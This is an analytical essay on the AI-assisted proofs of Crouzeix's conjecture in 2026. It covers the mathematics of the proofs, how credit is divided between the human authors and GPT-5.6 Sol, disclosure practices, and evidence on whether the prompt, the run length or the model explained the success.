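‖u‖² ≤ 2κ² − κ(κ² + m₁), or ‖u‖² + κm₁ ≤ κ²(2 − κ).

For the bound from below, compare mₙ with mₙ₊₁. Put y = Tⁿ⁺¹x. Since κ²x = T∗Tx and Eₙ commutes with T, κ²mₙ is the real part of (Tx)∗Eₙy. Using the identity once for n and once for n + 1 gives

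κ²mₙ = 2 Re (NⁿVTx)∗Vy − ‖y‖²,

mₙ₊₁ = 2 Re (Nⁿ⁺¹Vx)∗Vy − ‖y‖².

Now replace VTx with κNVx + u in the first line and subtract κ times the second. The long products cancel, except for the part that contains u:

κ²mₙ − κmₙ₊₁ = (κ − 1)‖y‖² + 2 Re (Nⁿu)∗Vy.

Nothing is known about the direction of y, but the right side cannot be very negative. The second term is at least −2‖u‖‖y‖, and the first grows with the square of ‖y‖. Whatever the length of y, their sum is at least −‖u‖²/(κ − 1). Therefore

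mₙ ≥ mₙ₊₁/κ − ‖u‖²/(κ²(κ − 1)).

Apply this to m₁, then to the m₂ that appears on the right, and so on. The sum telescopes. After n steps, what remains of the chain is mₙ₊₁/κⁿ, which tends to zero because the mₙ are bounded. The corrections form a geometric series, and adding them up gives

κm₁ ≥ −‖u‖²/(κ − 1)².

Putting the two bounds together eliminates m₁:

‖u‖²(1 − 1/(κ − 1)²) ≤ κ²(2 − κ).

If κ is above 2, the left side is at least zero and the right side is negative, which is impossible. At κ = 2.2, for example, the left side is about 0.306‖u‖² and the right side is −0.968. At κ = 2 both sides are zero, so there is no contradiction. There can't be one, because 2 is the best possible constant.

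This proves the bound for any region bounded by a smooth convex curve around W(A). Shrinking the region onto W(A) then gives Crouzeix's inequality.

### What the higher powers add

Suppose one uses only n = 1, as Crouzeix and Palencia did, and chooses f to make κ as large as possible for the given matrix and region. The function g₁f² is at most 1 in size, so the matrix it produces, E₁T², has norm at most κ. Since κ²m₁ is the real part of (Tx)∗E₁T²x, and Tx has length κ, it follows that m₁ ≥ −1. Combining this with the upper bound m₁ ≤ κ(2 − κ) gives κ² ≤ 2κ + 1, and hence the old bound κ ≤ 1 + √2.

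At κ = 1 + √2, these two bounds force m₁ = −1 and u = 0. The comparison between m₁ and m₂ then gives m₂ ≤ κm₁, or about −2.414. But the argument for m₁ ≥ −1 also gives m₂ ≥ −1, so the second power already rules out the 2017 constant.

The artificial example that Ransford and Schwenninger used in 2017 has this weakness. It satisfies every condition on f alone but fails when f² is also considered. In the example, T² is the identity, and the artificial companions give m₁ = −1 and m₂ = −1. If the companions had come from a positive weight, the identities would have required m₂ = −3.

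The same calculation works for any number of powers. When κ is above 2, the bounds combine to mₙ ≤ −κⁿ(κ − 2), while mₙ can never be below −1. So κⁿ(κ − 2) ≤ 1, and each extra power tightens the result:

| Highest power used | Resulting bound on ‖f(A)‖ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.414 |
| 2 | 2.206 |
| 3 | 2.107 |
| 5 | 2.029 |
| 10 | 2.001 |

Making this comparison for just f and f² would have set a new record by a wide margin. Reaching 2 takes all the powers, since for each fixed n the bound stays slightly above 2. The request to look at fⁿ, which came from Lorist and Schwenninger, was therefore a very good one.

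### The two proofs and the two ways of working

Both proofs start from the positive weight of 1999, use every power of f, and rely on the fact that the companions are functions of the same matrix as f(A). They use this last fact differently. Jin changes to a basis of eigenvectors, where the unwanted term is diagonal, and chooses samples that cancel it. Lorist and Schwenninger leave the term in place and use commutation to compare its effect at one power with its effect at the next, showing that it cannot grow fast enough to allow a norm above 2.

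Because their proof needs no eigenvectors, it doesn't need Jin's approximation by matrices with distinct eigenvalues. This helps keep it short, at five pages according to 凤凰网. Jin's fourth version is much longer, partly because it adds applications. Luo, whose own proofs followed later in August, says that Jin's proof uses an auxiliary basis and weighted sums, while the other uses a dilation lemma.

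The lemma has also been easier to reuse. Badea and colleagues, who call it the main new ingredient of the second proof, used it in place of Jin's sampling step. This reuse is evidence more about the lemma than about the model, since Lorist and Schwenninger wrote the lemma's general form.

| | Jin | Lorist and Schwenninger |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Neurosurgery resident, mostly self-taught in mathematics, with a preprint on numerical ranges from February | Two professional mathematicians, one with about ten years on this problem |
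| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT Work | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro |
| Choice of direction | Left to the model, under a prompt that asked for several approaches | Made by the two mathematicians, who asked about earlier routes and the powers fⁿ |
| Form of interaction | One long prompt and no further messages | Questions to the model over two days |
| Time | About sixteen hours for the run | 25 and 26 July for the questions, nine more days until the paper appeared |
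| Supplied by the model | The sample points and the extra sample at the origin | A quantity with a bound that holds for every power |
| Supplied by people | The problem, the adapted prompt and the final paper | The direction, the lemma and the written proof |
| Technique | Kernel inequality in a basis of eigenvectors | Comparison of successive powers on one vector |

The biggest difference is how much each side needed from the model. Jin's prompt demanded a complete proof, and the run ended with an argument that contained the sampling step. Lorist and Schwenninger needed only a useful hint, because they could do the rest. The hint was a bounded quantity, which a reader who did not know the 2017 argument might have passed over. Schwenninger had spent years with that argument and saw that the quantity fitted it.

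A false hint would have wasted some of the two specialists' time, and they would probably have noticed the problem while writing the lemma. In Jin's run, no human was reading along, so the model had to catch its own mistakes for sixteen hours.

The specialists' way of working also made it easier to describe where the ideas came from, because they can say which question they asked and what they did with the answer. Their ideas and the model's are still not completely separate. The disclosure statement credits the lemma to the specialists and the quantity behind it to the model, but the lemma largely explains why that quantity is useful.

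### What the comparison cannot settle

The table doesn't show whether Jin's prompt was necessary. Two experts got a proof without it, but they had years of knowledge that Jin lacked, and that knowledge may have served the same purpose as Jin's instructions. A specialist who says "look at the powers" has already ruled out most of the approaches that an agent in Jin's run might have had to try.

*Degeneracy of the Operator-Valued Poisson Kernel Near the Numerical Range Boundary* makes clear that Jin also knew the central tool of the field, so Jin's success does not show that a long prompt can replace expertise. Expertise alone was not enough to get a proof from ChatGPT either, as Townsend's year of failed attempts shows, though most of those were with earlier models.

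The model's setting also differed. If Pro reasons better on a single hard question than ChatGPT Work does, some of Lorist and Schwenninger's success is due to the setting. Two calendar dates are also not enough to calculate hours of computing, so one cannot say which proof took less computing to find.

To separate these causes, somebody would have to change one at a time, for instance by giving Jin's prompt to Pro or the specialists' questions to an agent in ChatGPT Work. The web would have to stay off, because both proofs are now online. The second case shows only that, in late July 2026, the same model also gave decisive help with this conjecture in a session that people directed. It does not settle whether the problem was unusually ripe, as the commentary from Washington University in St. Louis suggests.

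Schwenninger was due to give a keynote at the operator theory conference in Quebec City about the many attempts to solve the problem, and rewrote it that week to present the solution. In the interview, which also appeared in Dutch on 25 August (ter Denge, 2026, *UT'er kraakt twintig jaar oud wiskundeprobleem*), Schwenninger recalls a somewhat strange atmosphere at the conference. People were glad to see the problem solved, but many were wary of AI and afraid of becoming redundant. Schwenninger doubts that this will happen so quickly, but also calls it a little like the end of an era in which a mathematician could sit quietly and think about such problems.

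## What Jin did and what the model did

Lorist and Schwenninger explained what they asked the model and what they did with its answers. Jin put most of the working material online but wrote only a few sentences about who did what. This proof took about ten different tasks, and others besides Jin and the model contributed to them.

| Job | Who did it | Evidence and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Jin | Jin told Townsend how the conjecture came up |
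| Knowing the field | Jin and the model | Jin's February preprint; the older tools in the proof |
| Designing the search | Mostly OpenAI, with changes by Jin | The two prompts are very similar |
| Finding the sampling step | The model | Jin's disclosure statement |
| Assembling the first full argument | Probably the model | Nobody has described the run's final output in detail |
| Judging it correct before posting | The model's checking agents, and presumably Jin | Nobody has described how Jin checked it |
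| Simplifying it | Elijah Winners, for one simplification | Jin's acknowledgments |
| Extending it to other problems | Jin, perhaps with help | Jin does not say how these results came about |
| Writing it up | Jin and ChatGPT | Jin mentions the help but not how much there was |
| Bringing in experts | Townsend | Townsend found the preprint and asked colleagues to check it |
| Taking responsibility | Jin | Jin's disclosure statement |

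### Choosing the problem and designing the search

As far as anyone has reported, Jin picked the conjecture without a suggestion from a colleague. Other people who have solved problems with AI had more help choosing them. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when polynomial maps have inverses. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Alpöge thanked a friend, the mathematician Akhil Mathew, for asking about the problem.

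In the commentary from Washington University in St. Louis, Brett Wick suggests that choosing problems may become one of a mathematician's most valuable tasks. Wick thinks a problem suits a long machine search if it has a precise target, a large body of nearly sufficient theory, and intermediate claims that are easy to test. Crouzeix's conjecture has all three. But Jin told Townsend that the reasons for choosing it were its short statement and its link between matrices and shapes, so Jin seems to have chosen it out of interest, without asking whether it suited a machine.

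Wick gives Jin too much credit for the search itself. He compares what Jin "constructed" to an autonomous research group, and finds it notable that somebody thought to demand varied approaches, hostile checking and persistence all at once. OpenAI had already done this in its prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture. Jin saw that a prompt written for a problem about graphs could work for one about matrices, and adapted it less than three weeks after it became public. This was a good and timely idea, but a much smaller contribution than designing the search.

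### What "no formal training" leaves out

Yicai Global's wording comes from Jin's remark about being mostly self-taught. Xinzhiyuan's article on 网易 quotes the remark from an email to Townsend and Greenbaum, while 凤凰网 attributes it to an interview. The email is the more likely source, since there seems to be no interview in which Jin describes the session.

The phrase refers to courses, not knowledge. Jin's February preprint already dealt with the positive weight that the proof starts from. Townsend's first impression that the author was trained is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChatGPT had helped with the exposition. Crouzeix's opinion is stronger evidence. He told China Newsweek that the breakthrough was mainly due to AI, but stressed that Jin understood the conjecture.

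It is less clear whether this understanding helped the model during the run. Neither Wick nor China Newsweek mentions any mathematical hint in the prompt, and Jin had told the model not to open local files or past conversations. So Jin's knowledge probably mattered before the run, by leading Jin to the problem, and afterwards, in reading, rewriting and extending the argument.

### What the disclosure statement covers

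Jin describes the model's role in four sentences near the end of *The Numerical Range Is a 2-Spectral Set* (version of 7 August), under the heading "Data Availability Statement". Jin credits ChatGPT with the idea of the sampling step, including the extra sample at the origin, and points to the relevant formulas.

ChatGPT also "assisted with exposition, bibliography, and typesetting". Jin is the only author and takes full responsibility for the mathematics and the citations. In the acknowledgments, Jin thanks only Elijah Winners and does not mention the model.

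This statement is unusually exact about one step, but it doesn't cover who did the rest of the proof. In the introduction, Jin divides the argument into four stages, and the choice of samples is only part of one of them. The statement leaves open who thought of using the whole family of functions (1 + wf)/(1 − wf) and who noticed that the unwanted term becomes diagonal.

The sampling step depends on two ideas. The family H(w) provides the kernel to sample. The samples cancel the unknown numbers only because each eigenvector comes with just one of them, and without that fact there would be no reason to place eigenvectors at the sample points. Whoever found the sampling step must therefore have already had both ideas, at least in outline. Nobody who has described Jin's prompt mentions anything like them. If Jin did not supply them there, the model must have worked them out or recalled them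 during the run.

The stopping rule is further evidence for this, because the model would have broken it by stopping with only a clever choice of sample points.

The model probably produced a full argument, and Jin's statement singled out the new part, which would be natural because most of the other ingredients were standard. But the run may have ended with something rough or incomplete that took Jin substantial work to turn into a proof. The conversation record on GitHub may show which happened, but neither the specialists nor the journalists have quoted it on this point.

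### Whether the accounts conflict

In the MathWorld entry, Weisstein writes that Jin "gave a proof" and that GPT-5.6 Sol generated its key argument. This agrees with Jin's statement, with the slight difference that Jin refers to an idea rather than an argument.

Press accounts give the model more credit. According to 凤凰网, Jin set up the task and left, and the model produced the proof after about sixteen hours. Townsend told China Newsweek that Jin had given much the same account. Jin therefore seems to have privately credited the model with a proof, while crediting it in print with an idea.

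The accounts differ mostly because they describe different things. Townsend and the press were describing what came out of the run in July. Jin's statement accompanies the paper of 7 August, which contains much that cannot have come out of that run in its final form, such as Winners's simplification and the later extensions, so it would have been wrong to write that ChatGPT had produced this paper in sixteen hours.

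Jin had turned the run's output into a manuscript by the first version of 27 July, but nobody has said how much changed in the process. The press accounts are consistent with either light editing or a thorough reconstruction.

It is also unclear who worked out the extensions. Read strictly, the disclosure statement implies that Jin did, because it limits ChatGPT's other help to exposition, bibliography and typesetting. That may well be accurate, since many of the applications follow a common pattern once the general theorem is in place: find a positive weight, compute its total, and check the form of the unwanted term. Still, Jin does not say how these results came about, and an account of that would show more about what a self-taught mathematician can do with such a model than the sampling step does.

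### A stranger with the same prompt

Suppose that somebody with no interest in matrices had pasted Jin's finished prompt into ChatGPT Work in the middle of July. Since the prompt seems to have contained no private mathematical insight, and Jin did not intervene, the stranger would have had about the same chance of getting the sampling step as Jin had. (How good that chance was is a separate matter.)

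The stranger would have had trouble only after the run ended, because they could not have told the correct proof from the faulty ones that ChatGPT had given Townsend. Specialists also have good reason not to read an unsolicited proof of a famous conjecture from someone they don't know. Jin could present the argument in the language of the field, relate it to earlier results and answer Townsend's emails.

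A proof checker can replace part of this judgement. An article from Peking University describes two AI systems, Rethlas and Archon, that resolved a conjecture in algebra within 80 hours. Rethlas looked for a proof, and Archon turned it into Lean code that a computer could check. The researchers wrote that "no mathematical judgement was required from the human operator", but they found that a mathematician could speed up the work by guiding Archon. With such a tool, the stranger could have learned that the proof was right without understanding it. Somebody would still have had to confirm that the Lean statement expressed Crouzeix's conjecture, which is a much smaller task.

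Jin's expertise therefore helped turn the model's output into a theorem that others accepted, but it was probably not needed to produce that output.

### Jin without the model

Jin very likely would not have proved the conjecture alone in the summer of 2026. The February preprint did not address how to remove the companion, and specialists who had worked with the same weight for years had not found the sampling step. Ryan O'Loughlin told China Newsweek that without AI he would have expected someone in the field to find a proof within about five years.

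Lorist and Schwenninger got their hint from GPT-5.6 Sol before they had heard of Jin, so they would probably have finished without Jin's example, though perhaps less quickly. In that case, the theorem would have come about eight days later, with the perturbation lemma but without the sampling step.

Jin's contribution still has value, even though someone else would very likely have produced a different proof that summer. Mathematicians have often made the same discovery at the same time, and each still deserves credit. But the model was harder to replace than Jin, because without it there would very likely have been no proof that summer.

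### Jin as the author, the model as a tool

Townsend and Greenbaum titled their article *The Neurosurgery Resident Who Proved Crouzeix's Conjecture*. Chinese headlines in Xinzhiyuan, China Newsweek and 凤凰网 also credit a doctor with solving the problem, and only the 凤凰网 headline mentions GPT-5.6. In later papers, specialists cite the theorem under Jin's name, and Luo describes the method of the first proof as Jin's.

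There is a sensible argument for this. Mathematicians have used computers for decades without sharing credit with them. When Greenbaum and Overton used an optimisation method to search for counterexamples to this conjecture, nobody considered the software an author. Jin chose the problem, started the search, accepted the result and promised to take responsibility for it, which is roughly what people expect of an author.

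But the comparison with older software fails at the sampling step. Greenbaum and Overton decided what to minimise and how, and the computer returned numbers. Jin asked for a proof and got back an idea that no specialist had thought of in nine years of trying to improve on 2.414. If a colleague had emailed Jin the same idea, Jin would have owed them co-authorship of the paper, or at least credit for the central step. Jin did credit the model with that step, which is a good reason to think Jin did not regard it as an ordinary tool either.

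### The model as the prover, Jin as the client

The blog Quantum Calculus' *Crouzeix-Conjecture has fallen* gives the opposite description: "A machine has solved a conjecture in linear algebra." Jin appears there only as the Chinese surgeon who prompted the AI. The post is a lament for a beautiful problem rather than a close study of the proof, and it misstates the conjecture by using the numerical range of p(A) instead of that of A. But Crouzeix, who checked the whole proof, also gives AI most of the credit for the breakthrough.

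The example of the stranger with the prompt supports the view that the model proved the theorem. If anybody could have submitted the prompt, then submitting it is not proving a theorem, just as ordering a portrait is not painting it. And if a graduate student had gone away for sixteen hours and come back with this argument, mathematicians would credit the student with the proof.

Jin deserves credit for revising the paper and extending the theorem well beyond the original conjecture. But most of this work came after the inequality had been proved, so it is better evidence of who wrote the paper than of who proved the conjecture.

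A better reply is that the result depended on human judgement. The model could not reliably tell its good proofs from its bad ones, as Townsend's experience showed, and mathematicians could use its output only after competent people had read it. Jin was presumably the first of them. But checking the proof is not enough to make Jin its discoverer, because Townsend, Greenbaum and Crouzeix also read it and vouched for it, and nobody calls them its authors.

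The word "client" in the description is wrong. Jin had published on the same subject five months earlier, rewrote the work and promised to correct any mistakes in it, which a client doesn't usually do.

### A proof with no single author

In China Newsweek, O'Loughlin compared the breakthrough to a ten-piece jigsaw in which researchers had placed nine pieces over the years and AI added the last. Schwenninger likewise told ter Denge that Jin had found a conclusive solution with an AI prompt and that the AI had probably built on earlier research. One could also credit OpenAI's staff, who wrote most of the prompt, and Winners, who improved the proof.

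All of this is true and belongs in a fair history of the conjecture, but it is too generous as an answer to the question of credit, because the same could be said of nearly every theorem. Crouzeix and Palencia needed the weight that Delyon and Delyon had introduced in 1999, yet mathematicians still credit the bound of 2.414 to Crouzeix and Palencia. By custom, a result is named after whoever places the last piece, and in O'Loughlin's picture that was the AI. Spreading the credit over everybody also hides the most interesting fact about this proof, which is that we can identify the decisive step and where it came from.

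There is also a practical drawback, because anyone who finds an error in one of the applications to rings or ellipses needs a person to contact.

All three descriptions blur discovery and authorship by using one verb for both. The evidence indicates that the model discovered the decisive step and probably the first complete argument. Jin is the paper's author and is responsible for it. Weisstein's sentence, in which Jin gave the proof and GPT-5.6 Sol generated the key argument, comes closest to this, though if anything it slightly understates what the model did.

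### The same dispute over the Riemann hypothesis

Separating Jin's contribution from the model's would be hard even if Jin had a more usual background. In November 2026 Alpöge, who has a doctorate in mathematics from Princeton, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* (听雨, 2026) reports that some commenters credited the proof to Claude and thought Alpöge had only set it going, while others praised it as an epoch-making achievement.

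In their joint statement confirming the result, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library followed the older custom by calling it Alpöge's proof and congratulating Alpöge, according to Huxiu's *Lean与Mathlib社区正式确认Alpöge与Claude合作的黎曼猜想形式化证明正确* (2026). James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, took a view similar to O'Loughlin's, saying that AI had completed the last part after decades of human work.

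An author can honestly promise less about Alpöge's proof than about Jin's. Alpöge's proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, and the mathematician Shing-Tung Yau expects people to need up to five years to digest it. For now, people trust it because several independent checking programs accept it. The central part of Jin's proof takes a few pages, and Townsend worked through its hardest step in several hours with pen and paper, so one person can take responsibility for every mathematical statement, as Jin does.

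### What researchers should disclose

Wick thinks Jin's openness could serve as a provisional standard until mathematicians agree on a formal one. He asks researchers to name the model and mode they used, publish the prompt or its substance, and say which steps humans independently verified. They could do this on a CV or in a job talk without waiting for a journal's policy. Wick is thinking particularly of young mathematicians on the job market, because committees will want to know what they can infer about a candidate from a theorem.

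Jin's repository does very well by this standard, but the paper on its own does less well. It identifies which idea came from the model, but not that the idea came out of a sixteen-hour run without human intervention. Its disclosure statement names only "OpenAI ChatGPT", without the version or the Work mode. The paper also doesn't list which steps other people had checked.

According to China Newsweek, Luo states that GPT-5.6 Sol helped propose, refine and check both of his proofs and supplied several key ideas. He also says that he set the direction, chose the final routes, checked the arguments and took responsibility. A good disclosure would describe the model's ideas as exactly as Jin does and the human's work as fully as Luo does.

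After OpenAI announced its solution of an Erdős problem in May 2026, 16 mathematicians published a more official set of expectations, the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorses. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the declaration calls on researchers to disclose their use of AI, credit earlier work properly and publish in peer-reviewed outlets. It also warns against announcing results before other mathematicians can evaluate them through formal channels.

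Jin met the first two requests. The paper included the disclosure from its first version, and the fourth version carefully explains where the older tools came from. Such attribution matters more than usual with AI, because a model can reuse someone's method without mentioning them. Thomas Bloom had criticised OpenAI's cycle double cover proof for its lack of citations.

The record on peer review is weaker. The 7 August version is a preprint that no journal had reviewed, and the news spread worldwide a week later. It is hard to blame Jin for that, because Jin posted the paper quietly and the publicity came only after Townsend, Greenbaum and Crouzeix had checked it. Their checking was informal, but three specialists who rework a proof independently may well give it more attention than an ordinary referee.

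A researcher could follow all of these rules and readers could still disagree about whose theorem it is. Greenbaum told China Newsweek that mathematicians used to make their names by solving long-open problems, and that this may change if AI does most of the work in future proofs. If so, hiring committees and prize juries will need to know more than whether somebody used a model. In Jin's case, one more sentence saying whether the run ended with a complete proof and, if not, what was missing would have answered most of the open questions.

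## Whether the prompt and the long run made the difference

Jin's session combined an elaborate prompt, sixteen hours of unattended work and a model that had been on general release for less than three weeks. Any of these could explain why it succeeded, as could the state of the problem.

### Three explanations

The long search may have made the difference. This explanation assumes that the sampling step was one of a great many moves a model might try, that nothing obvious pointed towards it, and that the model would usually have missed it in a run of an hour or two. If the model had a 5 per cent chance of finding the step in any hour, its chance over sixteen hours would be 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56 per cent. Anybody who stopped it after one hour would probably have concluded that it could not do the problem.

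The length of Jin's run supports this only weakly, since it resulted from how the search went and was not a setting Jin varied.

The prompt's safeguards may also explain the result. On this account, GPT-5.6 Sol was able to find the proof, but without the rules on approach families, hostile checking and new rounds, it would have declared the problem open, followed the 2017 argument into its dead end, or accepted a proof with a gap. If so, the same model given a one-line request and the same sixteen hours would usually fail. This explanation overlaps with the one from search time, because a model may give up long before the sixteen hours are over. The instruction to keep going may have helped mainly by prolonging the search.

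Another possibility is that any strong enough model could have solved the problem. This explanation requires that published work already contained nearly everything the proof needed, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was the first model on sale that could combine it. In that case, almost any serious request would have worked from 9 July on, and an older model would have failed even with Jin's prompt.

### One success without a control

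If Sol proved the conjecture 70 per cent of the time with Jin's prompt, Jin's success would be equally likely whether the rate without the prompt was 5 per cent or 70 per cent. The success therefore doesn't show whether the prompt made a difference. Testing that would require running Sol without the prompt, which nobody has reported doing. Townsend's failed attempts can't serve as the control, since most of them used earlier models.

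Unreported failures make it even harder to judge whether the method helped. OpenAI's prompt was public by the middle of July, and anybody with a subscription could swap in another conjecture. If a hundred people did so, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, there would be about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them got a proof. The press would report that success and not the failures, and the story would look just like Jin's even though the method failed 99 per cent of the time. Nobody knows how many people tried.

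Companies select their results in the same way. At the start of August OpenAI published ten results, produced by an internal version of its next model, Astra, on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these releases closely, noted that OpenAI put the cost of each at under 2,000 dollars but did not say how many problems it had tried without success. A month later a mathematics account on Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2 per cent. The rumour has no named source, but the ten successes alone are as compatible with that rate as with one of 50 per cent.

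### A lower bound in 148 minutes

Phillip Kerger, of the University of California, Berkeley, also modelled a prompt on OpenAI's that month, for a problem in optimisation. The problem is to find how many evaluations it takes to get close to the lowest value of a convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) function of d variables, if each evaluation returns only the height and not the slope. A method from 1996 needs about d² evaluations, and the best proven minimum was about d, so for 100 variables the answer could have been anywhere between roughly 100 and 10,000. Kerger (2026) shows in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* that about d² are necessary, up to logarithmic factors.

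GPT-5.6 Sol Pro produced the first proof from one long prompt in 148 minutes, but that proof covered only very accurate answers. Kerger then gave the model a similar prompt and the first proof, and after another 230 minutes it produced a stronger result that also covers much rougher answers. Kerger writes that the model solved the problem and the author did not.

Most of the rules in Kerger's prompt are OpenAI's, including the use of up to 64 agents, though Kerger used an ordinary ChatGPT conversation and it is unclear whether the model could start dozens of agents there. Kerger departed from OpenAI's pattern in two relevant ways. The prompt told the model to assume that a complete answer was obtainable but didn't say which answer, so the model could look for either a faster method or a proof that none exists. Kerger also listed ten families of approach, with specific mathematics in each.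 The final proof uses two of them, an adversary that answers every query so that many functions remain possible, and functions built as the maximum of many linear ones.

So this is fair evidence that OpenAI's template works in another field, at least when an expert fills it with good leads, but no evidence that a run has to last sixteen hours. As far as anyone has reported, Jin's prompt contained no such leads.

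Kerger had also tried the problem with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. With those models, Kerger kept getting reports of great progress with one lemma left to prove, and the lemma never led to a proof. Kerger even told GPT-5.5 Pro to use maxima of linear functions, and it thought for four minutes. Kerger thinks Sol is a lot better than its predecessors and that the long prompt probably helped a lot too. The model and the prompt changed at the same time, so we can't tell from Kerger's experience how much each contributed.

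### Ninety minutes against twenty hours

Scientists who test thousands of hypotheses at once, for instance to find the genes involved in a disease, commonly use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It is meant to keep the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, below a level they choose. For about twenty years, statisticians believed it also worked for correlated, normally distributed data when the tests look for deviations in both directions. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample. In it, 96 of every 100 hypotheses describe no real effect, and a hidden common factor pushes their measurements one way and those of the real effects the other way. At a chosen level of 1 per cent, the false discovery rate is above 1.04 per cent.

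Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, gave GPT-5.6 Sol Pro only the mathematical definition of the procedure and asked it to prove or disprove the statistics conjecture. After about 90 minutes it returned the counterexample, a proof and code for the numerical check. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes* reports that GPT-5.5 had found nothing on the same problem after roughly 20 hours with several agents.

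Of all these results, this comes closest to a controlled comparison, because the person and the problem stayed the same. The older model had about thirteen times as long and made no progress, which is evidence against the idea that running time made the difference. Sol also kept working on a famous open problem for an hour and a half without being given ten rules on how to behave. Still, this is only one comparison, and Dobriban may have worded the two requests differently.

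The Benjamini–Hochberg conjecture also shows the risk of telling the model to assume an affirmative proof, as Jin's prompt did. Simulations and partial theory had made that conjecture seem very likely to be true, as Crouzeix's did, but it was false.

Dmitry Rybin likewise got a counterexample in graph theory from a few short prompts. Such successes are only partly comparable to Jin's. A counterexample is often easy to check, so a model that finds one needs less protection against accepting a wrong answer. Crouzeix's conjecture is true, and a proof of it has to be correct at every step and hold for every matrix.

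### Four thousand problems

The largest sample dates from 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9 per cent. It counted 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6 per cent of all the problems, and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems*. Townsend told the site that more errors would probably turn up.

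*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results OpenAI posted came from a single prompt to a single agent. Jin also used a single prompt. A single prompt can be ten pages long, so using only one doesn't show that elaborate prompts are unnecessary. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much instruction the model usually got.

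The model worked as a single agent and took on average the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result, so solving open problems does not generally require many agents or a sixteen-hour run. But the model was newer than Sol and may have needed less help.

A model at least as strong as the one Jin used got nothing publishable from about nine problems in ten, so success depends a great deal on the choice of problem as well as the model's strength. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a success rate of 45 per cent, presumably on a different selection. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI had not explained its procedure and that outsiders knew nothing about the failure rate. The total of 4,000 partly addresses that complaint. A list of the problems the model failed to solve would be more useful, because readers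 could then look for what the other 372 had in common.

| Problem | Model | Prompt | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crouzeix's conjecture (Jin) | GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT Work | One long prompt | About 16 hours | Proof |
| Cycle double cover | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, 64 agents | One long prompt | Just under an hour | Proof |
| Evaluations in convex optimisation | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | Long prompt with expert leads, then a similar one | 148 and 230 minutes | Proof, then a stronger one |
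| Benjamini–Hochberg, later attempt | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | Definition and a request to prove or disprove | About 90 minutes | Counterexample |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, earlier attempt | GPT-5.5, several agents | Not reported | About 20 hours | Nothing |
| About 4,000 open problems | Unreleased OpenAI model | Mostly a single prompt to one agent | About 3 hours of Pro computing per result | Results on 372 |

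Jin's run is by far the longest success in the table, and the only longer run failed. The table has too few runs, on problems too different, to show a trend, but nothing in it suggests that running for sixteen hours was the important factor.

### Was the problem ready?

In the Washington University in St. Louis commentary, Brett Wick distinguishes problems that need a new theory from problems where the ideas exist but nobody has searched among them in the right way. He lists the features he would expect the second kind to have.

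Crouzeix's conjecture has a precise target, a single inequality with the constant 2. It also has several quite different formulations, and the two proofs of summer 2026 ended up using different ones, Jin's a kernel inequality and the other dilations. A laptop can test a proposed lemma on thousands of small matrices in a few seconds. Wick also wants finite models that expose bad ideas, and for this conjecture, proving the finite case is enough to prove the whole.

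The match is weaker on bottleneck lemmas. Specialists had identified one, the older positivity condition on worst-case functions, but it fails for some 3×3 matrices, so a search concentrated on it would have been misdirected. Wick's last feature is a plausible chance that one new observation would remove most of the difficulty. One did, but before July the evidence for that chance was mixed, because Ransford and Schwenninger had found a limit to the 2017 estimate.

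The existing theory was very nearly sufficient. Lorist and Schwenninger remark that nearly all the facts in their proof were already in the one Crouzeix used to get 11.08 in 2007. They needed an explicit formula for the unwanted term, which Crouzeix had not stated, and they made a new use of the fact that the positive weights have a fixed total. They did not need the bound on the companion, which was the great advance of 2017. A proof about cosine functions that Jean Esterle published in 2015 loosely inspired their lemma. One could therefore argue that the problem had been ready for eleven years, but only in the sense that a short path to a proof existed. The path was not easy for people to see, since specialists worked on the problem steadily during those years and missed it.

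Crouzeix's conjecture was likely to score well, because Wick drew up the list after the proof, with the conjecture in mind. Other problems are a fairer test. Kerger's scores well, with a sharp target and a gap to close between two known bounds. The Benjamini–Hochberg conjecture scores badly on one important point, because the tests that were easy to run were misleading. Years of simulations supported the conjecture, and the excess that Dobriban found is tiny. Wick expects problems with misleading finite models to be hard for this kind of search, yet Sol needed only 90 minutes for this one. The list seems useful for deciding what to try first, but a low score isn't a good reason to drop a problem.

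### Two proofs in eight days

Wick also treats the second proof as a hint that the conjecture was within reach, because different people posted it only eight days after Jin's and took a different route.

But if the pieces had been in print since 2015, a proof could have come in any year since then, so their availability doesn't explain the date. Ryan O'Loughlin guessed that, without AI, somebody would have found one within about five years. If proofs arrive at random with an average wait of five years, the chance of an independent second proof within eight days of the first is about 0.4 per cent. The release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July explains the coincidence much better, since both sides used it and had what they needed by 27 July.

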